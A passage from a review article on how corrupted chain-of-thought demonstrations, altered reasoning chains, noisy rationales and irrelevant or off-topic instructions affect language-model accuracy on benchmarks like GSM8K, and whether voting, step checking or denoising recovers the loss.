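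Damaging GPT-4's own steps had a much larger effect. The researchers told it to go through the word letter by letter but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy dropped to about the same level as when GPT-4 gave only an answer, even when the demonstration first showed the real letters and the prompt asked GPT-4 to keep thinking of them. Many of its answers were now plausible words related to codes or computing, such as "encryption" and "Javascript".

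GPT-4 therefore needed to write out the letters itself, but the letters in the demonstration did not have to be correct. It can put the word together from decoded letters but not from asterisks. This is probably also why Wei and colleagues' rows of dots did not help.

The demonstration with a shift of 14 also makes the same mistake at every step, unlike Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales. GPT-4 did not copy the mistake, but the prompt contained only four wrong letters, and the description of the cipher contradicted them.

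GPT-4's written steps did not fully determine its answers either. It correctly decoded 70 of 100 common words encoded with a shift of 13, but for 55 of those 70, the letters in its steps were wrong. It decoded only 26 of 100 improbable strings, such as "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge. GPT-4 tends to produce likely words, and 13 is by far the most common shift on the internet. A model can therefore reach a right answer after wrong steps, even when the steps help overall.

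### Sound demonstrations that no longer help

By 2025, researchers were asking whether demonstrations helped at all. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) damaged the demonstrations they gave to three of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They used the full GSM8K test set and 5,000 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

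In Noise50, they replaced a random half of the tokens with "XXX". In other versions, they shuffled all the words or replaced every word with "XXX". In the examples they print, only the demonstration's solution changes, not its question. They did this to eight ordinary demonstrations, eight with solutions by the stronger model Qwen2.5-Max, and four with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. In most cases accuracy did not fall significantly. The 72-billion-parameter model did as well with Noise50 as with intact demonstrations, or slightly better.

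In 2022, shuffling the numbers and sentences in demonstrations lowered text-davinci-002's score by more than 25 points. Intact demonstrations hardly helped the Qwen models, so there was much less benefit to remove. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing demonstrations and several numbers of them, and a prompt with none usually did as well or better. The share of the gain kept with altered demonstrations is meaningless here, because calculating it requires dividing by a gain of about zero. For the same reason, the test can't show which parts of a demonstration these models use.

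The change has more to do with training than with size. The older Llama 2 7B and original Qwen 7B gained clearly from demonstrations, and so did the small Llama 3.2 1B. But the newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without any, although it is much smaller than the two older models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need examples.

They also conclude that the stronger models largely ignore the demonstrations, citing attention maps from Qwen2.5 7B. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and they were low for the demonstrations. But the paper's error counts for another model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggest that "ignore" is too strong. Its total score on GSM8K was almost the same with eight demonstrations as with none, yet it failed 92 problems only without demonstrations, 91 only with them, and another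 91 both ways. The model always picked the most likely token, so the demonstrations must have changed what it wrote on the 183 problems it failed only one way, although they did not make it more accurate overall.

### Scoring and style

Some of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from a scoring error. Common test software took the last number in a model's output as its answer, even when the model had put a different number in the box for the final answer. In one case the model had boxed the correct answer, 6, but the software recorded 12. Demonstrations raised scores by teaching models to finish in the expected way. When Cheng and colleagues read the answer from the box instead, the prompt without demonstrations scored higher.

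*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. With one GSM8K demonstration, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0% under a rule that looked for the answer in the data set's own format. When the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer, the same solutions scored 86.9%. Sixteen demonstrations raised the score under the original rule to 81.1%. Anyone who relied on that rule alone would have wrongly concluded that the demonstrations had taught the model arithmetic, and could also have wrongly concluded that damaged demonstrations had impaired it.

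The main comparison covers three models from 2024. For prompts with demonstrations, the table gives the best GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, across the tested settings, which used one to sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations.

| Model | Problem only | Problem and "Let's think step by step" | Demonstrations from GSM8K | Demonstrations by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
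| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Sound demonstrations from GSM8K lowered the score of Mathstral, Mistral's specialised mathematics model, by almost 10 points. Qwen lost only 1 point in its best setting. (The paper's text gives a loss of about 5 points, but that leaves out the highest figure in its table.) Llama, a general-purpose model, scored 13 points higher with the demonstrations than with the problem alone, but no higher than with a simple request for steps. None of the three is a reasoning model like o1 or DeepSeek-R1, so the losses may not be the same size in such models.

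Pushkin and colleagues think the demonstrations distract a model by making it adopt someone else's style. The last column supports them, because solutions the models wrote themselves did much less harm to Mathstral and slightly helped the other two. Cheng and colleagues found that Ministral 8B also seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in its demonstrations. A model that loses 10 points when given sound demonstrations is not ignoring them. Imitation of style might also explain why half-erased demonstrations sometimes worked better than intact ones, since they leave less style to copy, but neither group tested this.

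### Forty misleading demonstrations

The strongest evidence that newer models can still learn from demonstrations comes from longer prompts. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to prepare 40 extra demonstrations per task, then corrupted them in two ways. They changed the final answer but kept the correct rationale (false-answer demonstrations), or changed the steps but kept the answer (false-rationale demonstrations). For GSM8K, they changed the steps by swapping addition with subtraction and multiplication with division, so the total of Leah's and her sister's chocolates, 32 + 42, would become 32 − 42.

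With four or five demonstrations, either kind of damage made little difference. With 40, either kind cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and on a task about dates. In another task, however, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. False answers lowered accuracy the most there, because the model learned to say "yes" for "no" and the reverse, while false rationales with correct answers had little effect. The model had 8 billion parameters, and earlier work had suggested that only much larger models could learn reversed labels from a prompt.

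Yang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on prior knowledge when given a few demonstrations, and more on the demonstrations when given many. They also plotted the probability of each token in example outputs and found that it fluctuated more after misleading demonstrations than after sound ones. They interpret the fluctuation as lost confidence, which is plausible but rests on a case study.

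The best-supported explanation for why these results differ from the earlier ones is the number of demonstrations. Accuracy fell as Yang and colleagues added more demonstrations, damaged in the same way, to the same tasks. The studies that found little effect from bad logic used one, three or eight demonstrations. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues listed the effect of more incorrect demonstrations as an open question.

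The kind of damage probably matters too. A row of "XXX" contains no rule for a model to follow, whereas swapping operators puts the same mistake in every demonstration. Consistency alone can't be enough to lower accuracy much, because the same swaps hardly mattered in a short prompt. The task also affects what a model can learn from the demonstrations. A model can easily learn to reverse yes and no, but random wrong numbers contain no general pattern for producing the next one, and accuracy on GSM8K fell more gradually.

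The two studies also used different models. Cheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models and explicitly told them to reason step by step. Their clearest result came from a model nine times as large as the one Yang and colleagues misled. Neither group gave a 72-billion-parameter model 40 demonstrations with swapped operators, so it is unknown how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

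Yang and colleagues also tried useful demonstrations, with long chains of thought written by reasoning models. The instruction-trained Qwen2.5 32B scored 83.2% on GSM8K with short handwritten demonstrations and 89.5% with the best of the long ones. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who found little benefit from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But the comparison doesn't include a score for a prompt without demonstrations. If short demonstrations lower a model's accuracy, as they did Mathstral's, replacing them with long ones could raise the score without teaching the model anything.

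Models still need demonstrations when nothing else in the prompt shows what the output should look like. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, had six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters turn programming requests into logical formulas with a particular layout. They deleted as much of the demonstrations as they could while keeping the output for two test inputs equivalent. On average they removed 65% of the characters, mostly ordinary prose, while the labels and formulas tended to remain. They removed 86% for Llama 3.3 70B and 52% for Llama 3.1 8B.

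### Damaging the model's own chain of thought

Because reasoning models barely need demonstrations, researchers have begun to corrupt the chain of thought itself. They stop the model partway, change what it has written and let it continue. The cipher experiment gives a reason to expect an effect, because GPT-4 depended on the content of its own steps. This can also happen in ordinary use, for instance when a search tool inserts faulty text into a model's chain of thought.

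von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and added 231 science and 326 logic problems chosen in the same way. They interrupted each correct chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

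The table lists the seven changes, with examples from a problem about finding the two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64.) The table also shows how much longer or shorter the chain became, not counting the inserted text. "Middle model" is the median of the nine models, and the last column is for the smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

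| Change | Example | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite all the steps so far | "Hmm" and "Let me see" disappear | −37% | −37% |
| Add another model's correct step | The new number is 500 + 10a + b | +6% | +14% |
| Add a wrong step | Faulty logic or arithmetic | +16% | +32% |
| Insert random characters | A step full of stray letters and symbols | +18% | +111% |
| Insert a false fact | A made-up rule about multiplying by 9 | +20% | +66% |
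| Start an unrelated chain | Thoughts on bias in machine learning | +35% | +146% |
| Insert text from Wikipedia | A passage about slavery and the US Constitution | +158% | +665% |

The models recovered from nearly every change, and most kept near-perfect scores. The smallest model was the weakest, and early changes did more harm than late ones. After the passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. The same model followed the unrelated chain about machine learning for a few sentences before identifying it as unrelated.

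Recovery often made the chain much longer, which takes more time and computing power. The median is more informative than the average because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote chains at least 330% longer after every kind of change, including another model's correct step. The interruption itself seems to have caused most of that model's extra length. Irrelevant prose added a lot of length for every model, while random characters usually added much less. The characters make up only a third of the altered step, so a model may still be able to read it, much as a person can read misspelt text.

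Rewording the chain lowered accuracy most consistently, although the researchers checked 100 reworded chains by hand and found their meaning intact. They attribute the drop to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These normally made up about 15% of sentences and became more frequent after most kinds of damage, but they fell to about 8% after rewording, and the chains became shorter. The comparison isn't quite even, because rewording changes everything up to the point where it is applied, while the other changes affect only a single step.

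A direct test gives the explanation some support. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" immediately after each change. This raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points for unrelated chains inserted at the 10% mark, but by only about 1 point for wrong steps. Prompting a model to doubt therefore helps it return to the subject, but has little effect on how it responds to wrong steps, from which most of the models already recovered.

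Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of the damaged chains it continued from the smallest model. The smallest model was robust on 67% of those it continued from QwQ-32B, hardly more than the 65% it achieved on its own chains.

These results probably somewhat overstate the models' robustness. All nine had already solved every problem, so the experiment does not show how well they recover on problems near the limit of their ability. Some of the "wrong" steps, which another language model wrote, may also have been right. The example the researchers print correctly describes the new number as both 500 more than the original and 12 less than nine times the original.

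### Completing someone else's faulty solution

Ordinary models recover less reliably, especially small ones. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution from the GSM8K data set and asked them to finish it. Putting a wrong result into one of the given equations lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%.

| Model | Sound beginning (%) | Wrong calculation (%) |
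|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |

In one problem, GPT-4o-mini did not correct "42 + 14 = 54", halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash labeled "40 − 7 = 89" a typo and solved the problem correctly. The paper marks only the losses of Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B as statistically significant, so the 7 points that GPT-5.2 lost may be due to chance.

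Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points here, whereas a reasoning model built on it was among those that mostly recovered in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. Training to write long chains may explain the difference, since it teaches a model to check its work and gives it room to do so. But the two experiments used different problems, and the reasoning model was continuing its own work. Reasoning training also does not help models find every kind of error. In another test, von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first mistake in a finished chain. The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B did about equally well on arithmetic (76.0% and 76.4%, respectively), but scored 2.8% and 50.8% on sorting words.

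Aravindan and Kejriwal made four other changes to the GSM8K solutions. Redundant but true remarks, such as the year in which a character was born, lowered accuracy by 0% to 6%. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered small models' accuracy by about 7%. Leaving out steps lowered accuracy by about 15%, but the prompt then went straight to "Therefore, the answer is:", which also made the models less likely to work out the missing part.

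Changing the units was the only kind of damage that stayed difficult for the largest models, with losses of 20% to 30%. This is surprising because the altered solutions were still correct. In one, a man jogs 30 minutes a day for 8 days, and the solution gives the total as 14,400 seconds when the question asks for hours. A model that left its answer in seconds would have the right amount of time but the wrong number, so part of the loss may come from failing to convert the result back rather than from faulty reasoning.

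## Whether voting on answers or checking steps repairs the damage

If a bad prompt makes a model solve a problem less often, some of its attempts should still succeed. A researcher can keep the prompt, let the model answer several times, and try to pick out a good attempt. If this works, it would show that the model can still solve the problem, only less often. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell whether the model never produced the right answer or the method missed it.

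### How the two methods choose

Self-consistency chooses a model's answer by vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models solve each problem many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most frequent final answer. One problem asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if the first stop was after 20 miles and the second was 15 miles before the end. PaLM's most likely solution was 60 − 20 = 40, but two of its randomly sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. The method assumes that sound solutions agree on the answer more often than faulty ones do.

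Self-verification tests each candidate answer against the problem. In the original version, which Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, the model works backwards from the answer to a hidden number in the problem. In the cafeteria problem, the cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. To check the answer 9, the model has to find x if the cafeteria has x apples, uses 20, buys 6 and ends up with 9. It should get 23, which matches the problem. The wrong answer 27 would give 41. The method selects the answer with the most matches. Before checking, the model has to rewrite the question and answer as a statement. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* that it can make mistakes in this step, and they use a fixed template instead.

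*Towards A Unified View of Answer Calibration for Multi-Step Reasoning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-verification differently, as choosing the solution with the largest number of confirmed intermediate steps. Its comparison is the main evidence on damaged prompts.

### Voting with imperfect demonstrations

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested voting on answers with flawed demonstrations in the prompt. They replaced the numbers in each rationale with random ones but kept the correct final answer. In one example, a parking lot had 7 cars, 6 more arrived and "7 + 6 = 5". The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, of LaMDA-137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

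| Demonstrations | One answer | Vote over 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Imperfect | 14.9 | 23.4 |

Voting improved LaMDA's arithmetic with both correct and imperfect prompts, but it showed no sign of undoing the damage done by the imperfect one. That would have narrowed the gap between the two prompts, which instead grew from 2.2 points to 4.3. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that voting can "fill in the gaps" left by imperfect prompts. LaMDA did score higher with the imperfect prompt and voting (23.4) than with the correct prompt and a single answer (17.1), but that comparison uses voting for only one of the prompts.

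There was also little damage to undo in LaMDA. Irrelevant numbers had lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy by 21 points, but those demonstrations ended in wrong answers, and LaMDA's accuracy started much lower, so it could not fall as far.

### Step checking with irrelevant demonstrations

The damage was greater in the tests by Deng and colleagues. They reused the no-coherence and no-relevance prompts of Wang, Min and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a widely used OpenAI model of 2023. The test problems came from SVAMP and MultiArith, two collections of arithmetic word problems. For voting and checking, the model wrote ten solutions per problem. Accuracy is in per cent.

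| Problems and demonstrations | One answer | Voting | Step checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, standard | 78.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| SVAMP, no coherence | 75.4 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP, no relevance | 29.5 | 43.9 | 66.6 |
| MultiArith, standard | 97.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| MultiArith, no coherence | 96.5 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| MultiArith, no relevance | 23.0 | 40.7 | 75.0 |

Incoherent demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5's score by at most 3 points, leaving little to repair. Irrelevant ones lowered it by 49 points on SVAMP and 75 on MultiArith. Voting narrowed the gap between the standard and irrelevant prompts to 40 and 57 points, and step checking narrowed it to 19 and 23. By this measure, voting removed about a fifth of the loss and step checking about two thirds.

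Deng and colleagues suggest that checking breaks the problem into tasks so simple that a bad prompt hardly affects them. Checking may also help because a calculation about hair doesn't fit the facts of a problem about something else, so comparing it with the problem rules it out however often it turns up. Deng and colleagues did not test either explanation.

In the same paper, GPT-3.5 solved 72.8% of SVAMP and 87.0% of MultiArith when it was given no demonstrations and only asked to think step by step. Both figures are higher than any that voting or checking achieved after irrelevant demonstrations, so deleting the demonstrations would have been simpler and more effective than either method. The model hardly needed demonstrations, and the irrelevant ones led it to wrong answers.

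It's also unclear whether step checking really found its correct solutions among those written under the bad prompt. If it only chose among the ten, at least 75% of the MultiArith problems had a correct solution among them, and voting missed many of these. But the paper also scores how well a solution's steps avoid contradicting one another. With standard demonstrations on MultiArith, this score was 7.8 for single solutions, 10.2 after voting and 46.6 after step checking, which is close to the 47.5 for solutions written without demonstrations. Selecting from a pool should not usually change the score so much. Perhaps step checking brought in solutions written without the demonstrations, in which case part of its advantage would come from removing the bad prompt.

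### Combining votes and steps

Deng and colleagues also combine the two methods in one score:

D = a(n/N) + (1 − a)(m/M)

D is the score of one solution. N is the number of solutions the model has written for the problem, and n is the number that end in the same answer as this one. M is the number of steps in each solution, which Deng and colleagues make equal by cutting or padding solutions, and m is the number of steps in this solution that count as correct. The weight a ranges from 0, where only the steps matter, to 1, where only the votes matter. The solution with the highest D supplies the answer.

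Suppose there are ten solutions of three steps each. Solution A has 6 votes and 1 confirmed step, and solution B has 3 votes and 3 confirmed steps. With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.47 and B scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so B wins with half as many votes. If votes have weight a and steps have weight 1 − a, A's lead in votes is worth 0.3a and B's lead in steps is worth 0.67(1 − a), so A wins only when a is above about 0.69.

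For the same N and M, an extra confirmed step outweighs any lead in votes if the weight a is below 0.29, and an extra vote outweighs any lead in steps if a is above 0.91. The best weight lay between these two values in 8 of the 10 cases that Deng and colleagues tried, all with undamaged prompts. The improvement from combining the two methods could be small. On GSM8K, voting alone gave 87.1%, checking alone 82.3% and the combination 88.3%. The best weight also varied by task, so choosing it requires some problems with known answers. The comparison with damaged prompts covers only pure voting and pure checking, but its results suggest giving the steps more weight when the demonstrations may be irrelevant.

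### When the majority is wrong

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote over 40 attempts will almost always pick the right answer. If a bad prompt pushes that 60% into a single wrong answer, the vote picks the right answer only about one time in ten, which is worse than the 40% chance from a single attempt.

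Voting can lower accuracy even when the prompt is undamaged. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, a vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on most of the hard science problems studied. Neither agreement among a few early answers nor the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted which problems were safe to vote on.

A bad prompt is especially likely to cause shared errors, because every attempt starts from the same text. Repeating the attempts averages out the randomness in the model's choice of tokens, but not a mistake that the prompt makes likely each time. Step checking gives some protection, since even a popular answer has to fit the problem, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake when it checks.

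### Stray thoughts in sound rationales

The NoRa ("noisy rationales") data set tests these methods on tasks for which the model needs demonstrations. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* Its 26,391 questions cover addition in base 9 and base 11, turning commands into sequences of actions, and working out family relationships. Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so 6 + 7 is written 14 (one nine and four units). GPT-3.5 solved 7.2% of the base-9 problems without demonstrations and 46.4% with three clean ones.

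Zhou and colleagues insert extra thoughts between the steps of a rationale, leaving the question, the original steps and the right answer unchanged. An irrelevant thought is true but useless, such as a remark in the middle of a sum that Earth has five oceans. An inaccurate thought is on topic but wrong for the task, such as "5 + 9 = 14", which holds in ordinary arithmetic but not in base 9, which has no digit 9. The later steps don't depend on the inserted thoughts, so deleting them restores the sound rationale. The base-9 rationales have eight original steps. Light noise adds two thoughts, and heavy noise adds six.

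Across the tasks and noise levels, irrelevant thoughts lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4 to 19.8 points, and inaccurate thoughts lowered it by 2.2 to 40.4 points. The largest losses were in base 9. The table shows some of those results as percentages, for a single answer and for three attempted repairs. In self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own answer without outside help. Contrastive denoising is Zhou and colleagues' own method.

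| Three demonstrations, base 9 | One answer | Self-correction | Voting | Contrastive denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.4 | 24.3 | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| Heavy irrelevant noise | 26.6 | 12.7 | 36.2 | 57.2 |
| Light inaccurate noise | 23.2 | 18.4 | 32.7 | 54.0 |
| Heavy inaccurate noise | 6.0 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 48.4 |

Self-correction roughly halved accuracy with clean demonstrations and with heavy irrelevant noise. It helped only where the model was getting almost everything wrong. Voting added 15 points with clean demonstrations, 10 with heavy irrelevant noise and 1.5 with heavy inaccurate noise. In base 11, voting slightly lowered accuracy under heavy inaccurate noise, from 3.6% to 3.3%. As with LaMDA, voting widened the gap between good and bad prompts. The inaccurate thoughts may have led the model to repeat the same errors, or right answers may have been too rare to win a vote. Zhou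 and colleagues do not report how the wrong answers were distributed.

Using more demonstrations did not offset the heavy inaccurate noise either. In base 9, accuracy fell from 11.3% with one noisy demonstration to 5.7% with five, whereas clean demonstrations raised it from 24.8% to 50.5%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that misleading demonstrations do more harm in larger numbers.

Mismatched demonstrations were much less harmful. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the questions among the three clean demonstrations, so that each was paired with the solution to a different sum, accuracy hardly changed (45.5%). All three solutions still showed how to add in base 9, whereas the passage about Patricia's hair contains no method that would help with a problem about chocolates.

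### Cleaning the demonstrations first

Contrastive denoising repairs the prompt before the model answers, and it requires one demonstration known to be clean. The model sees each noisy demonstration beside the clean one and rewrites the noisy explanation five times to match the clean one's style of reasoning. The procedure discards rewrites that no longer reach the demonstration's known answer, picks two of the rest at random, and builds two new prompts from them, each with the clean demonstration added. The model answers five times in total, and a vote selects the final answer.

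With heavy inaccurate noise in base 9, this method raised accuracy from 6.0% to 48.4%, slightly above the score for a single answer after clean demonstrations. Averaged over all tasks and types of noise, the improvement was 17.8 points. Part of the gain comes from having a clean demonstration. Placing it beside the noisy ones, with no rewriting, already gave 30.7%, and using it alone, without voting, gave 24.8%. The rewriting seems to help, but a fair test would compare it with a single clean demonstration plus voting.

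The method also needs noisy demonstrations with correct answers, because it uses those answers to filter the rewrites, and a model capable enough to do the rewriting. When the demonstrations contained a moderate number of inaccurate thoughts, the method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro in base 9 arithmetic from 21.2% to 76.7%, while Meta's Llama 2 70B stayed at 2.7%.

### Flaws put in on purpose

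Some researchers add flawed material to a prompt to improve results. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct rationale and one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong ones by shuffling the numbers, the same kind of damage that lowered text-davinci-002's score by almost 13 points. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with correct rationales alone to 79.0% with both kinds. With voting, it rose from 71.0% to 86.2%.

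The flawed rationales didn't hurt, probably because they were labelled as wrong and shown alongside correct ones. It's less certain that the model learned which mistakes to avoid, as Chia and colleagues believe. All five kinds of flawed rationale they tried helped, including irrelevant ones, which contain no mistake that a solver would be likely to make. Their baseline of ordinary rationales was also weak on some tasks, and on SVAMP it scored 67.2%, below the 69.3% for answer-only prompting. A useful control would have replaced each wrong rationale with an extra correct one.

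*Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023) puts unlabelled flaws in the demonstrations to prepare a model for flawed problems. The researchers replaced words with synonyms ("She eats three repasts per day"), repeated a sentence or gave away an intermediate result. GPT-3.5 and two small Llama 2 models generally did better on such problems when more of the demonstrations had the same flaw. Typing errors were an exception, perhaps because the models' training data already contained many of them. This remedy requires the user to know in advance what kind of flaw to expect.

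### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the LaMDA, Deng or NoRa experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer work on voting uses undamaged prompts, and it gives little reason to expect voting to protect a reasoning model from a damaged prompt. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from sampling more answers level off early in modern models and sometimes reverse, because the models already solve most of the problems in one attempt.

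Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 answers from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. If a damaged prompt did mislead a reasoning model, its wrong answers might therefore agree even more than GPT-3.5's did. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident did not beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, data set and model, after correction for the number of comparisons.

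The closest recent test with damaged input is *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which adds distracting material, such as random documents, to the model's context rather than adding noise to demonstrations. Strong reasoning models still lost a good deal of accuracy. As a remedy, the paper proposes further training that rewards a model for identifying the helpful information, so it doesn't show whether voting or step checking would have been enough.

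## Irrelevant, misleading and meaningless instructions

When a model solves as many problems with a damaged instruction as with a sound one, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have identified the damaged instruction as useless and ignored it, or it may make little use of the meaning of any instruction.

### Five kinds of instruction for one task

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) compared good and bad instructions for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" does not imply "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". The model answers yes or no, so guessing is right about half the time.

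| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
| Extremely misleading | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
| None | [premise] [hypothesis] |

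The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and included several sizes of Google's T5 and of T0. T0 is a version of T5 that its developers had trained on more than 60 data sets with hundreds of handwritten prompts, none of them for this task. Webson and Pavlick trained most of the models further on 4 to 256 solved examples, all with the same instruction. For GPT-3, they instead put 16 demonstrations in the prompt.

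Given solved examples, the models did as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. Misleading instructions had no consistent effect. T0 did better with moderately misleading instructions than with extremely misleading ones, ALBERT did the opposite, and GPT-3 did about equally well with both kinds and with proper instructions. Nearly every model did much worse with no instruction.

However, solved examples also show what the task is, so a model that has them may not need the instruction. Runs without examples are a better test of whether the instruction matters. In those runs, most models, including GPT-3, did little better than guessing, so their scores don't show how they process instructions. T0++, the version of T0 with the most training data, scored 78% with the question "Are we justified in saying" and also 78% with "Is this grammatically correct?" Every sentence in the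 set is grammatical, so a model that judged grammar correctly would always have said yes and scored 52.7%. With a remark about Middle English inflections in place of the question, T0++ still scored 72%.

Webson and Pavlick concluded that good scores do not show that a model has understood its instruction. Someone who understands instructions should do better with a good one than with an irrelevant one, and these models mostly did not. T0++ was a partial exception. When it was given no examples, its average score was significantly higher with proper instructions than with any other kind. This suggests that training on more instructions had made it more sensitive to their meaning.

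The models did better with an irrelevant remark between the two sentences than with nothing there, so they were not simply skipping that text. Part of the advantage came from punctuation. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark, and removing these marks substantially lowered the scores of ALBERT and the smaller T0. Removing them from proper instructions made no significant difference to those two models. A person who saw a passage followed by a quoted claim and a question mark might also guess that the question was whether the claim is true. Webson and Pavlick compared the models with how they expected people to behave, not with human scores on this task.

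The answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when it had to answer "no" for an implication and "yes" otherwise than with the usual answers. T0 learned much faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models learn to associate certain sequences of parts of speech with a subject area, and that this association sometimes overrides the prompt's meaning.

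### A search for off-topic prompts that work

Webson and Pavlick wrote their instructions before the tests and, apart from the check on punctuation, did not revise them. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, instead searched for off-topic instructions that raise accuracy. They used system prompts, texts placed before the user's question to set how the model should behave.

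To start the search, a generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate prompts. It is told to avoid the subject of the task and words such as "correct" or "verify", and to write about rituals, sealed rooms or secret protocols instead. A word filter then rejects any candidate that contains a forbidden term, such as "equation", "calculate" or "number" for mathematics. The model under test answers a batch of training problems with each remaining candidate as its system prompt, and the candidate's score is the share of problems the model answers correctly.

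The generator next receives the five best candidates and writes 24 variations on them. These go through the same filter and scoring, mostly on new problems, with a few kept from earlier batches. After three such rounds, the researchers run the highest scorers on a separate validation set. They choose the best one and measure its accuracy on test problems not used in the search, without changing the model's parameters at any stage.

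The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on GSM8K gives the model the role of "the archivist who feeds the inquiry into the brazier" until one symbol is left. The instructions are to use few words and not to describe the smoke. The last instruction is to end the response with a line that begins "Final answer:".

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH500 (competition mathematics), four sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and MuSR (murder mysteries). PromptWizard is a program that uses information about the task to improve a prompt for a particular benchmark.

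| Model | Step-by-step request | Best of six other general prompts | PromptWizard | Off-topic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

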